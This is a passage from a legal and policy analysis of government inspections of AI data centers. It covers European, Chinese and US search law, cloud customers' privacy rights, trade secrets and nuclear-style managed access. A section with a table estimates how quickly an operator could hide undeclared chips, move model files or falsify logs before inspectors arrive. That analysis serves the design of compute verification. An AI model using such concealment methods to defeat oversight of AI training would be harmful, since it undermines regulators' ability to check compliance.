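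The amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028, so inspectors have fewer rules to check until then. For most of the rules, documents and access to the system are more useful than a visit to the servers, and the Act lets authorities conduct some inspections remotely. A physical visit would make sense mainly if officials thought a company was lying about its equipment or hiding records.

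The EU has written a clearer inspection power in Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The article lets the Commission inspect the premises of the largest platforms and search engines and demand explanations of their algorithms and data handling. A similar article for general-purpose models would close much of the gap.

### European limits on business searches

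European inspectors must also respect Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, the home and correspondence. The Convention binds Britain and every EU member state. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) includes a statement by the minister responsible, Liz Kendall, that the bill is compatible with Convention rights.

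The European Court of Human Rights extended this protection to companies in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002). In November 1985, French competition inspectors had visited 56 construction companies at the same time to look for evidence of bid-rigging on public works, and had taken several thousand documents. The Court held that a company's offices could count as its "home" under Article 8. It found a violation because the officials alone had decided the number, length and scope of the inspections, without a judge's warrant or other adequate safeguards.

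A warrant isn't the only way to provide those safeguards. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), competition officials without a warrant inspected a bakery company that they suspected of fixing prices, and the company was fined for not fully cooperating. The Court accepted that effective review by a judge afterward could make up for the lack of a warrant. The Czech courts had considered the fine and the price-fixing case, but they had not properly reviewed whether the inspection was necessary, how long it took or how much it covered. Czech law also had no clear rule on destroying the copies officials made. The Court therefore found a violation, by four votes to three.

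*Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015) is an example of effective court review. Commission officials inspected the German railway company's offices in 2011 because they suspected it of favoring its own subsidiaries when it sold electricity for trains. The EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission did not need a judge's permission beforehand because the company could later ask the EU courts to review both the law and the facts. If a court annulled an inspection decision, the Commission could not use the evidence from that inspection.

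Deutsche Bahn nevertheless won part of its case. Before the first inspection, the Commission had told its officials about a separate complaint that the inspection decision did not cover. They came across documents about it, and the Commission ordered two more inspections. The Court annulled those two because the Commission could not use one inspection to look for evidence on a matter outside that inspection's scope. The same principle would limit an official who entered a data center to check its backup generators and used the visit to find out what an AI tenant was training.

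European and American inspection law differ partly because of their legal texts. The Fourth Amendment mentions warrants, and American courts treat them as the normal requirement. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which doesn't mention warrants, allows an official intrusion that has a basis in law and is necessary for a legitimate purpose. Judges applying it therefore consider all the safeguards together, and they give governments more freedom in offices than in homes. An American business can usually get precompliance review, while a European company may have to admit the inspectors first and challenge the inspection afterward.

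Court review after an inspection preserves surprise and lets a judge consider what the inspectors did instead of what they planned to do. It works well when the main danger is that officials will use improper evidence to fine the company, because a court can exclude the evidence, but it protects trade secrets poorly. If an inspector copied a model's files without good reason and someone stole the copy, annulling the inspection would not get the model back. A European data center law would be safer if it required inspectors to get a judge's permission before copying model files, even if it let them count chips without permission.

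Regulation 16 probably satisfies these cases, although it doesn't require a warrant. A company can ask a court to review an inspection, and it can appeal to a tribunal against an enforcement order or a fine. But the decision in *Delta Pekárny* depended on what the courts had actually examined. If British judges refused to look closely at why an inspector had removed a server, the company would have a good argument under Article 8.

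### Police inspections in China

In China, the police inspect data centers under the Ministry of Public Security's *Provisions on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Organs*, which took effect in November 2018 and expressly cover companies that provide internet data center services. Police give priority to companies in their first year of service and to those that have had a security incident or a crime on their networks in the past two years.

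An on-site inspection requires at least two officers, who show their police identification and a notice from a police authority at county level or above. They don't need a judge's warrant, and the rules don't require them to announce the visit in advance. They can enter machine rooms and offices, question managers, copy relevant information and check that security measures are working. Police can also test a company's systems remotely for weaknesses, but they must announce the time and scope beforehand and not disrupt the network. They may bring in private security companies to help.

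Besides protection against hackers, officers check whether a company keeps user logs, blocks prohibited content, and gives the police technical help with national security and criminal cases. At a data center, they also check whether the operator has recorded who rents its servers or places machines there. The new American rule on remote access to chips depends on the same kind of customer information.

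The rules limit police to using the information for network security and require them to keep business secrets confidential. But network security is a broad purpose, and the police authority that wants the inspection also issues the notice for it. A company can sue an agency afterward, somewhat as in Europe. However, *Delta Pekárny* requires the later review to be effective, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so companies in China have much less protection in practice.

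Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised penalties and added an article on AI. The article provides for support for computing infrastructure and stronger safety supervision, but it doesn't create a new power to enter data centers. In late 2025, the ministry also published a draft replacement for the 2018 inspection rules. It is unclear whether the ministry has adopted it.

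Chinese regulators can inspect AI workloads more directly under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. When regulators inspect an AI service, its provider must explain the source, amount and type of its training data, how workers labeled the data, and how the algorithm works. The provider must also supply the technical and data support needed for the inspection. Together with the police rules, this gives Chinese officials access to the machine room and an explanation of the model. But the measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover a model that a company has trained but not yet released.

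## Whether data centers are a closely regulated industry

Chinese police can enter a data center for a routine inspection without asking a judge. American officials could do the same against an owner's wishes only in an emergency, or if courts treated data centers as a closely regulated industry, like gun shops and mines. No appeals court seems to have ruled on this. The government would have to establish four things:

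1. An industry can be closely regulated even if it is new.
2. The rules on data centers are extensive and specific enough that owners should expect inspections.
3. Data centers pose a clear and significant risk to the public.
4. Inspectors need to enter without a warrant, because operators could otherwise hide violations.

The inspection statute would also have to limit officials' discretion, but Congress can do that through careful drafting.

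### A young industry with little history of supervision

Northern Virginia's data center boom began when AOL moved to Ashburn in 1997, according to Giella (2026), in *America's biggest data center state faces new regulation*. For most of the time since, the state has tried to attract data centers, and it has offered them tax incentives since 2010. When Governor Abigail Spanberger announced new rules in September 2026, she said that Virginia had lacked "a clear or coordinated plan" for dealing with their effects. She was criticizing earlier governments, but a company's lawyers could quote her as evidence that owners had no reason to expect inspectors.

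The U.S. Supreme Court doesn't require a long history of regulation to treat an industry as closely regulated. In *Burger*, which involved a junkyard, New York had licensed vehicle dismantlers only since 1973 and had added the inspection power in 1979, three years before the police visit. But the Court also described vehicle dismantling as a new branch of the junk trade, in which New York City and Brooklyn had allowed warrantless inspections for at least 140 years.

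Data centers did not develop from an industry with a long history of close regulation. The best candidate is the telephone exchange, since governments have regulated telephone companies for more than a century. But in 1980 the Federal Communications Commission decided not to regulate data processing services the way it regulated telephone service. A data center also resembles a warehouse, but in *See v. City of Seattle* the Supreme Court held that a warehouse owner could not be prosecuted for refusing a warrantless inspection.

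A new industry can qualify as closely regulated. Nuclear power had no predecessor industry either, and the Court still gave it as an example of one that should qualify. But Congress required licenses for civilian nuclear plants from the start, whereas data centers operated for decades under little more than ordinary building, fire and electrical codes. The government would therefore need strong evidence of regulation and danger to make up for data centers' lack of history.

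### The rules in force in late 2026

*Data Center Legislation Targets Footprint* (Jones, 2026) reports that the United States had no single federal system for regulating data centers as of October 28, 2026. States have moved faster. California's governor signed seven laws in September, listed by bill number in Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026). *Spanberger presents slate of data center regulation proposals* (Heckt, 2026) reports on a Virginia order, and *Governors take major actions on AI* (Teale, 2026) covers it alongside other states' measures. *From Server Farms to Security Concerns*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes Florida's law and the federal rules on data and investment.

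| Rule | Status | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| California's seven laws | Signed September 21, 2026 | Grid costs, water use, energy efficiency, environmental review |
| Virginia's Executive Order 22 | Signed September 18, 2026 | Transparency from developers, environmental protection, jobs |
| Florida's SB 484 | In force since July 1, 2026 | Electricity costs for sites of 50 megawatts or more, foreign ownership |
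| New York's moratorium | Signed in 2026 for one year | Very large data centers |
| Federal export controls | In force | Where advanced chips go, and some remote use of them |
| Federal data and investment rules | In force | Transfers of sensitive data to certain countries, foreign investment |

Los Angeles lost *Patel*, the hotel case, partly because most of its hotel rules resembled those for other businesses. The state laws on data centers are more specific to the industry. Miller (2026) reports in *Calif. legislature sends data center bills to governor* that technology and business groups complained that California's package unfairly singles out data centers. That complaint would help the government in a Fourth Amendment case, because courts give more weight to rules that are specific to an industry.

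The federal rules are weaker evidence because export controls apply to anyone who ships controlled goods and the investment rules cover many industries. In *Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a brief from Google, which runs many data centers, for the point that nearly every business would be closely regulated if general rules were enough.

The larger problem is that the state laws focus on water and energy use. Under *Burger*, the rules must make an owner aware that officials will carry out "periodic inspections undertaken for specific purposes." One California law requires developers to estimate the water use of new data centers, and another requires existing ones to report it, according to GovTech. Operators must also file annual energy efficiency reports (Song, 2026, *California data center regulations*). A company that files these reports can expect questions about water and electricity,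 but the reports give it no reason to expect an official to count its chips or read its logs. The published summaries of the laws describe disclosures, payments and permits but do not mention routine visits.

The government could reply that the rules in *Burger* were thin too, but those rules required vehicle dismantlers to keep an inventory of exactly what the police came to check. The equivalent for AI would be a register of chips and the jobs they run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes registers detailed enough for someone to repeat a training run, and estimates that operators could set them up within a year. None of the rules in the table requires a domestic operator to keep such a register.

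Several bills in Congress would add more rules:

- Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act would make operators disclose their owners and their energy and water use, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*.
- Representative Debbie Dingell's Federal Data Center Bill of Rights Act would require a federal permit to build and operate a data center. Existing sites would need one from 2028, as Edwards (2026), in *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*, reported.
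- The Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centers pay for grid upgrades, won a vote by 417 to 3 in September, according to Hale (2026), in *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*. That same month a senator blocked a bill with a similar aim, according to Weaver (2026), in *Senate Democrat blocks data center electricity costs bill*.

Courts look at rules in force, so these bills don't yet count toward close regulation. The permit in Dingell's bill would come closest to the licenses that helped make guns and junkyards closely regulated industries. But her bill is about energy, water, noise, jobs and local services, so it would make a surprise check of cooling water much easier to defend than a surprise examination of a training run.

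The present rules are therefore probably too sparse to make data centers a closely regulated industry, at least for AI inspections. That could change quickly, since state legislators introduced more than 300 data center bills in the first weeks of 2026, by ArentFox Schiff's count.

### Whether the danger is in the building or the computing

Mine inspectors check for roof collapses and gas explosions because these hazards make mines dangerous. Data centers have batteries, diesel generators and high-voltage equipment, but so do many other industrial buildings. A power or cooling failure at a data center could also disrupt hospitals and banks. That risk would justify inspecting the generators, but it has little to do with AI.

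AI researchers worry mostly about what customers use data centers to compute. Wasil and colleagues list mass surveillance, autonomous weapons, misuse by criminals or hostile groups, and loss of human control over AI systems, all harms that a model could cause anywhere, regardless of where it was trained.

The companies could compare themselves with hotels. The Supreme Court held that hotels do not inherently pose a significant risk, even though a few guests commit crimes there. Many data center operators likewise rent out space and power without seeing what their tenants do, and most of that work, such as payroll, video and medical records, is harmless. Crusoe could add that any danger from OpenAI's models comes from OpenAI's business, so the government should regulate AI developers rather than their landlords.

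The government could answer that the Court has never required the danger to be on the premises. The guns in *Biswell* threatened people outside the pawnshop, and the junkyards in *Burger* were a market for cars stolen elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a data center could be dangerous because of what it lets people make. Training the largest AI models takes tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, which few sites have.

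The government's argument is convincing for sites built to train large models, but not for ordinary data centers. A campus with 400,000 AI chips, even if many of them are used only to answer users' questions, is closer to a gun dealer, whose main business is selling something dangerous. A building that rents racks to hundreds of businesses is more like a hotel, where only a small share of the guests are criminals.

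The government could still have trouble proving the danger. In *Dewey* the Supreme Court described mining as among the most hazardous industries in the country, which accident records could confirm. Large training runs have no comparable record of deaths and injuries, so a judge would have to rely more on experts' predictions. Detailed findings by Congress would help, because courts usually give them considerable weight. The Court's nuclear example also suggests that judges don't have to wait for a disaster before treating an industry as closely regulated.

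### What an operator could hide in two hours, a day or a week

Nobody seems to have published data on how quickly a large site could hide violations, so the table gives rough estimates for a campus like Abilene. It assumes that each rack holds 72 chips and that ten crews can each remove five racks a day. Such racks weigh more than a ton and have cooling pipes that the crew must drain and disconnect.

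| Action | 2 hours | 24 hours | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a job and move the model files | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Delete or alter logs | Can delete them, but leaves a gap | Can edit the most important ones | Can write a consistent false history, except in records that others hold |
| Change the network cables | Can switch off links in software and unplug a few cables | Can unplug many links in one building | Can probably rearrange much of the site |
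| Move racks | A few at most | About 50 racks, or 3,600 chips | About 350 racks, or 25,000 chips |

Under the inspection plan suggested earlier for Abilene, the extra power used by about 40,000 undeclared chips would trigger a visit. Those chips would fill about 556 racks, which would take the crews 11 days to remove. An operator hiding only 1,000 chips would have to move 14 racks, which it could do within a day. Either way, staff would see the work and security cameras would probably record it. Baker and colleagues note that cameras are already standard in data centers.

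Software is much faster to hide. A 2-terabyte model takes less than three minutes to copy over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. Logs take seconds to delete but much longer to fake convincingly, because the operator, its tenants and the electric utility may all keep separate records. The utility's data could be particularly useful, since *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that training leaves a pattern in a site's power use that takes a lot of resources to disguise.

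### Whether a warrant would spoil the surprise

Warrantless entry would do little to stop the fastest kinds of concealment, because staff could end a job and delete logs while inspectors were signing in at the security desk. Inspectors also would not need it to find 40,000 undeclared chips, because they could get a warrant long before the operator removed them all.

The power to inspect without a warrant would matter most for evidence that takes a few hours to a couple of days to hide or alter, such as cables, a few dozen racks or logs that need careful editing. Even then, an ex parte warrant obtained before the first visit would preserve surprise just as well.

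The government could object, as Scalia did in *Patel*, that officials could have used ex parte warrants in all four industries that the Supreme Court has accepted as closely regulated. It could also rely on *Dewey*, where the Court worried that getting a warrant before every inspection might alert mine owners. Warrants for frequent inspections would also take up judges' time. In *Burger*, the New York police unit inspected 5 to 10 junkyards and similar businesses a day.

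Data centers would need far fewer warrants. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and Giella counts 398 in operation there. Visiting each one once a year would require about eight warrants a week. A law that covered only the largest AI sites might require a few dozen warrants a year nationwide. The agency could prepare those applications in advance, because such sites are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal a facility with the computing capacity of 100,000 H100 chips, though they can't rule it out.

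The government can argue danger most strongly if the law covers only the largest AI sites, but limiting the law this way also makes warrants easy to get, which weakens the case for inspecting without them. The government would have a better argument if inspections had to be very frequent. Weekly unannounced visits to 40 sites, for example, would require 2,080 warrants a year, and a judge would add little by approving inspections of the same site 52 times.

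A company might also argue that cameras and tamper-evident seals, which the IAEA uses on nuclear material, make surprise inspections unnecessary. That argument might fail under the First Circuit's decision in the lobster boat case, because running government cameras all day in a private server hall would probably itself be a warrantless search.

### Whether Congress can create the exception

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's "death spiral" objection applies especially to inspection laws. If such a law could by itself lower an owner's expectation of privacy, Congress could remove the warrant requirement for any business by passing one. *The Junking of the Fourth Amendment*, a law review comment on *Burger* and a related case, objected that the Supreme Court was expanding an exception that let legislatures authorize warrantless inspections. In *Patel*, the majority remarked that Los Angeles "wisely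 refrains" from arguing that its inspection ordinance made hotels closely regulated.

The Court has let one statute both regulate an industry and authorize inspections of it, as the junkyard law in *Burger* and the mine safety law in *Dewey* did. The best reading is that an inspection power can't justify itself, but other rules in the same statute can help justify it.

A law that did nothing more than let inspectors enter any data center would therefore fail. Congress would have a much better chance if it also licensed the sites, required chip inventories, set security standards for model files and made companies report serious incidents.

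The requirement that an industry be dangerous limits Congress's ability to add rules just to get the inspection power, because more rules for hotels would not make hotels dangerous. A judge could also ask whether the other rules would be worth having even if inspectors always needed a warrant. Requirements for chip inventories and incident reports would pass that test.

The companies at Abilene could also argue that they invested billions of dollars before any such law existed, so they never chose to enter a heavily supervised trade. None of the Supreme Court's four decisions depended on whether the business opened before the rules, but the objection has some force because the exception is based on what owners expect. Congress could address this objection by requiring inspectors to get warrants for the first few years, while the licensing rules became established. New York licensed vehicle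 dismantlers for six years before adding the inspection power.

In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court rejected the *Burger* exception under the state constitution. State inspectors in New York might therefore need a warrant for a data center even if the Fourth Amendment didn't require one. The state constitution wouldn't bind federal inspectors.

### Estimates for ordinary data centers and very large AI sites

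Most data centers run business software, store files or rent space to many customers. A law could treat them separately from very large AI sites, such as those with more than 100 megawatts of AI chips and supporting equipment on a shared network. At Abilene's power use per chip, that is about 50,000 chips. Congress is considering a similar distinction. A bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centers above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

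Courts could treat such a narrow class as its own industry. They have considered vehicle dismantlers separately from other car businesses, and boarding and training kennels separately from other animal businesses. The percentages below are rough judgments of how likely a federal appeals court is to classify each type of site as closely regulated.

| Type of site | If Congress adds only an inspection power to the 2026 rules | If Congress passes a detailed licensing law for that type of site |
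|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data center | 5% | 20% |
| Very large AI site | 15% | 60% |

Ordinary data centers get low estimates because they resemble hotels, and more regulation would only partly make up for that. The estimate for large AI sites rises much more under a licensing law, which would supply the missing rules for an activity that Congress could plausibly find dangerous. Since *Patel*, lower courts have also applied the exception to industries with a weaker case for it, including massage businesses. The estimate stays no higher because the Supreme Court has called the exception narrow, and the evidence of danger would still be partly predictive.

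Even if a court called a licensed AI site closely regulated, the site could win by showing that inspectors could get warrants without losing surprise. The government would have perhaps a 60 percent chance of overcoming that argument, assuming the statute set clear limits on the time, frequency and scope of visits. Appeals courts have often accepted that warrantless inspections are necessary, but inspectors would need fewer warrants for these sites than for most industries. Combining this estimate with the chance that a court would call the sites closely regulated gives a 36 percent chance that it would uphold warrantless inspections of very large AI sites under a well-written law.

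## Customers' data and trade secrets in an inspected data center

Inspectors who may lawfully enter a data center still need a separate legal basis to read its customers' data. If a court decided that very large AI sites were closely regulated, inspectors could walk onto the server floor without a warrant, but the companies that rent space or computing there would keep their own Fourth Amendment rights.

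### The operator's rights and the tenant's

In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that a landlord could not give police permission to search a house he had rented out. Three years later, in *Stoner v. California*, it held that a hotel clerk could not let police into a guest's room. By the same reasoning, Crusoe's consent to entry at Abilene doesn't cover Oracle's racks. Oracle can open the racks and hand over its chip inventory, but it is less clear whether it can also hand over OpenAI's models, which are stored on machines that Oracle owns.

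A tenant that keeps its own servers in a locked cage has the clearest claim, since the cage is much like a rented storage unit. A cloud customer owns none of the hardware, so its claim depends on its rights in the data.

In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who was lawfully in an apartment conducted a search when he moved a turntable to read its serial number. Looking at the parts already in view would not have been a search. An inspector on the server floor could therefore read a label on the front of a rack, but would need authority over the tenant's equipment to pull out a tray.

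### The third-party doctrine, Carpenter and Chatrie

The main obstacle for a cloud customer is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to a bank's records of a customer's checks and deposits in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Taken literally, the doctrine would leave OpenAI with no constitutional claim to anything on Oracle's machines.

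The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had obtained at least seven days of a suspect's cell phone location records from his phone company without a warrant. The Court held 5–4 that this was a search. It reasoned that location records reveal far more than a list of phone numbers, and that people can hardly avoid creating them because modern life requires a phone.

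The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a credit union robbery in Virginia, police got a warrant ordering Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the building. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. On June 29, the Court held 6–3 that obtaining the location data was a search, even though the data covered only two hours and came from Google. It sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

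Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, compared the location history to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers. That comparison helps AI developers, because a company surely regards its unreleased model as its own. But the decision concerned people's everyday use of their phones, and renting 400,000 chips is not an everyday activity. The Court has also given companies weaker privacy rights than individuals since *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950).

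Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but based it on property law. Google's terms described the data as the user's information and let him edit, export or delete it. A person who hands his car keys to a valet still owns the car, and a tenant can object to a search of a house he doesn't own. Gorsuch also noted that computer data can be property under Texas law, which would help OpenAI at Abilene. No other justice joined his opinion, but the National Law Review suggests that it shows how the third-party doctrine could develop.

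Justice Samuel Alito's dissent contains the best arguments for a regulator. He pointed out that *Miller* still governs bank records, and that the majority gave no clear test for other kinds of data, such as purchase histories. He also argued that police had received only facts that Google extracted from its files, not the files themselves. That last argument is hard to reconcile with the majority's result, but a court might still accept it for a report of how many chip-hours a customer used. Some courts have continued to apply the doctrine to digital records. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, cites a 2025 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court found no general expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

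Inspectors do not always need a criminal warrant under *Chatrie*, because Kagan tied the usual warrant requirement to searches for evidence of a crime. In a regulatory inspection, the tenant can probably insist on the protections that *Camara* and *Patel* gave building occupants and hotel owners, namely an administrative warrant or a chance to object before any penalty.

### The Stored Communications Act

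The Stored Communications Act, a federal statute, also protects cloud customers. Its wording fits AI clouds quite well, even though it is part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which Congress passed before smartphones or location databases existed, as The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* points out. It covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services," which describes Oracle's cloud but probably not Crusoe's building. It also covers data that a provider's computers create by processing what a customer sent, which seems to include a trained model.

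Under the Act, a cloud company generally can't volunteer a customer's files or records to the government. Oracle therefore could not show inspectors OpenAI's data just to be helpful, although OpenAI could agree to it. What officials need to compel disclosure depends on the material:

- An administrative subpoena is enough for a customer's name, address, connection times and means of payment.
- Most other records about a customer require a criminal warrant or a court order based on specific facts relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. A routine inspection has no such investigation behind it.
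- Files require a criminal warrant or, when the company only stores or processes them for the customer, a subpoena or court order with advance notice to the customer.

Using a subpoena to get files is constitutionally doubtful in criminal cases. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that investigators needed a warrant for the contents of emails, even though the Stored Communications Act did not always require one. A regulator would have a better argument for using a subpoena, because *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) requires only a chance for review before someone is punished for refusing to comply. But the tenant whose files the agency wants would need that chance, as well as the cloud company.

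To prevent tampering in the meantime, the Act lets officials order the cloud company to make a backup copy of the files within two business days, before the customer learns of the demand. The customer then gets notice and has 14 days to ask a court to block disclosure. This is similar to the sealed copy suggested earlier for server logs, though two days would give someone time to delete the logs.

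Lawful entry is no defense to a violation of the Act. In 1990 Secret Service agents with a search warrant seized a computer from Steve Jackson Games, a game publisher. The computer ran an online bulletin board and held 162 unread private emails. A federal court awarded damages under the Act to the company and to users whose email the agents had taken.

For the Abilene campus, the Constitution and the Act together probably lead to these results in a routine inspection:

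| What inspectors want | Who can object | What they probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings and door logs | Crusoe | Consent, a subpoena or an administrative warrant |
| Chips and cables in the racks | Oracle | Consent or an administrative warrant covering Oracle's racks |
| The customer's identity and payments | Oracle | An administrative subpoena |
| Detailed logs of the customer's usage | Oracle, and perhaps OpenAI | OpenAI's consent or a new statute |
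| Models, training data and code | OpenAI | OpenAI's consent, or a new statute with notice and review |

Congress could amend the Act when it passes an inspection law. If the new law only authorized inspectors to examine "records," cloud companies would have a good argument that the Act's restrictions still applied.

### Lu's analysis of compute monitoring

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a student article from Stanford published before *Chatrie*, is the most detailed study of these questions for AI. It examines laws that would make cloud companies report on customers who train large models. It concludes that the government can probably demand usage figures, that the Fourth Amendment probably protects encrypted content, and that forcing a company to build a decryption tool would probably violate the First Amendment by compelling speech.

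Lu's argument on usage figures starts from *Smith*. Cloud companies record how much computing each customer buys for their own business purposes, as telephone companies recorded dialed numbers, and appeals courts have treated internet addresses the same way. The argument is convincing for monthly totals but less so for a log of every job, which might reveal a developer's methods, and *Carpenter* protected location records even though the phone company had created them for its own use. Lu's argument also concerns only the Constitution. The Stored Communications Act would still block a demand for many customer-level records, but not a demand for a site-wide total.

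Banks offer a precedent for identity checks. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* notes that banks must collect customer information and report suspicious activity, and argues that this is not surveillance of customers' finances. But Congress responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which generally requires federal agencies to notify customers before obtaining their bank records. The Act exempts bank examiners, and a data center law could make the same distinction between routine supervision and investigating a particular customer.

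Lu compares encrypting a file to locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr had objected in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, and that the government may try to translate a letter it lawfully holds. This dispute matters less after *Chatrie*, in which the Court protected location data that Google could read and use. A tenant's claim to its files therefore no longer depends on whether it encrypted them. Encryption matters more in practice, because an operator without the key can't give inspectors a readable copy.

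A cloud company's terms of service might still count as the customer's consent, but courts disagree. A federal court in California held that a OneDrive user had consented to Microsoft's scans by accepting its terms, while the Sixth Circuit held in *Warshak* that an email provider's right of access did not eliminate its customers' reasonable expectation of privacy. Ordinary users can argue that people rarely read the terms, but OpenAI could not, because its lawyers presumably negotiate its cloud contracts. An inspection clause in a negotiated contract would be much better evidence of consent than standard terms of service.

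Lu also asks when a cloud company becomes an agent of the government, so that the Fourth Amendment applies to its searches. Appeals courts have held that companies act privately when they choose to scan for child sexual abuse material, even though federal law requires them to report what they find. A law ordering a cloud company to look inside customers' training runs would be different, because the company would have no reason of its own to look.

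The compelled speech argument is the weakest of the three. Courts have treated encryption code as speech, but the main cases involved academics who wanted to publish it, and the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein*. A decryption tool that runs inside a data center communicates little. Lu answers that companies have promised customers privacy, so forcing them to provide such a tool would make them act against their stated values, but banks that promise discretion must still open their books to examiners. A court nearly decided the issue in 2016, when Apple resisted an order to write software that would help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way.

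A regulator could order the tenant, which holds the key, to decrypt a particular file. Companies, unlike individuals, can't refuse on the ground of self-incrimination. Such an order would be safer than using a general decryption tool, because theft of the tool would put every customer's data at risk.

The First Amendment objection is stronger when a law requires companies to give opinions. Governments can usually make businesses disclose plain facts, such as the length of a training run. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers' training runs for models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Lu argues that judging whether a model could do so is too subjective to count as stating a plain fact. An inspector who reads a serial number doesn't require the company to give an opinion.

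### When business records describe other people

Unlike OpenAI, most people whose information is in a data center can't afford to fight a subpoena. The servers may hold users' conversations and personal details from training data, and a tenant that runs a hospital's software holds patient records. Hans (2018), in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, argued that the law of regulatory searches fits such records badly. Judges developed it for buildings and paper files, and under the third-party doctrine only the business could object to a search of records about its customers. In *Patel*, for example, hotel owners sued over registers that described their guests.

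For example, in 2014 New York's taxi regulator released trip records in response to a public records request, after trying to disguise the taxis' and drivers' license numbers. A computer scientist recovered the numbers, and a graduate student then used photographs of celebrities getting into taxis to work out where they had gone. The inspection law at the time contained few rules on what happened to the data after the regulator collected it.

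Hans proposed returning to the limits in *Camara* and also requiring narrow tailoring, meaning that an agency collects no more than it needs for its purpose. He thought New York's demand for drop-off locations, later at issue in *Wheely*, went further than it needed to for detecting tired drivers. Hans had worked with Uber and Airbnb, which had an interest in such limits, though neither company paid him.

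*Chatrie* has since weakened the claim that customers have no right to object, but they can't use such a right if they never learn of the search. Courts also have not required searches to be strictly tailored, and in the lobster boat case the First Circuit declined to require the least intrusive method. A data center law would therefore need to set its own limits, such as barring inspectors from copying user conversations and requiring them to delete anything they collect by accident.

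### Trade secrets and the risk of leaks

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health and safety data that it gave the Environmental Protection Agency to register pesticides. The company objected when Congress let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

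The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. The statute guaranteed confidentiality from 1972 to 1978, so the agency's use or disclosure of secrets submitted in that period could be a taking that required compensation if it breached the guarantee. After 1978 Monsanto knew the agency might disclose its data and accepted that risk in return for registration.

If a data center law promised confidentiality and Congress later broke the promise, companies would have a claim for compensation. The government might avoid paying if the law announced from the start that the agency would publish secrets, but *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) makes this less certain. In that case, the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit like permission to sell dangerous pesticides. An AI developer would argue that permission to run its business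 isn't a special benefit either.

An inspector who sees a secret and keeps it confidential has probably not taken property. Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, officials who disclose confidential business information without legal authority face up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. The Act mainly covers federal officers and employees, so a law that relied on private auditors or foreign inspectors would need its own penalties for disclosure.

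Punishing an inspector who steals a secret also can't make it private again. A stolen model could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. The government might not owe the owner compensation for the theft, because courts generally treat an act as a taking only if the government authorized it. Congress could provide for damages, as it did for chemical inspections.

A company can protect a model file by keeping inspectors' devices away from its machines, because nobody can memorize the file. The company also has to control what inspectors see, because an experienced engineer could remember a chip layout, a cooling design or the way the racks connect.

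### Managed access at uranium enrichment plants

Managed access is one way to protect customers' data and trade secrets during an inspection. It places agreed limits on inspectors, such as fixed routes or covered equipment. The chemical weapons treaty and the Additional Protocol to nuclear safeguards agreements both allow it, but inspections of uranium enrichment plants are the closest model for a data center.

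Centrifuge enrichment plants spin uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, connected by pipes in groups called cascades. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can make bomb material if its owner rearranges the pipes or feeds the uranium through again. The IAEA needed to check for this, but the owners did not want inspectors to learn how their centrifuges worked. That knowledge was commercially valuable and could help another country build a bomb.

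Between 1980 and 1983, countries with centrifuge technology worked out a compromise with the International Atomic Energy Agency and its European counterpart, Euratom, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the cascade halls, usually 4 to 12 a year at a large plant. The operator had to let them in within two hours of a request. They followed agreed routes, looked for changes in the piping and could take radiation measurements, but they did not examine the inside of a centrifuge.

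Inspectors at an enrichment plant can see how centrifuges are connected without learning how one works, and inspectors at a data center could similarly check how racks are connected without reading a model. But rearranging pipes takes much longer than two hours, whereas a data center operator can switch off network links in software almost at once. The enrichment approach therefore suits checks on chips and physical cables much better than checks on what the chips are computing.

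### Counting chips in a shared hall

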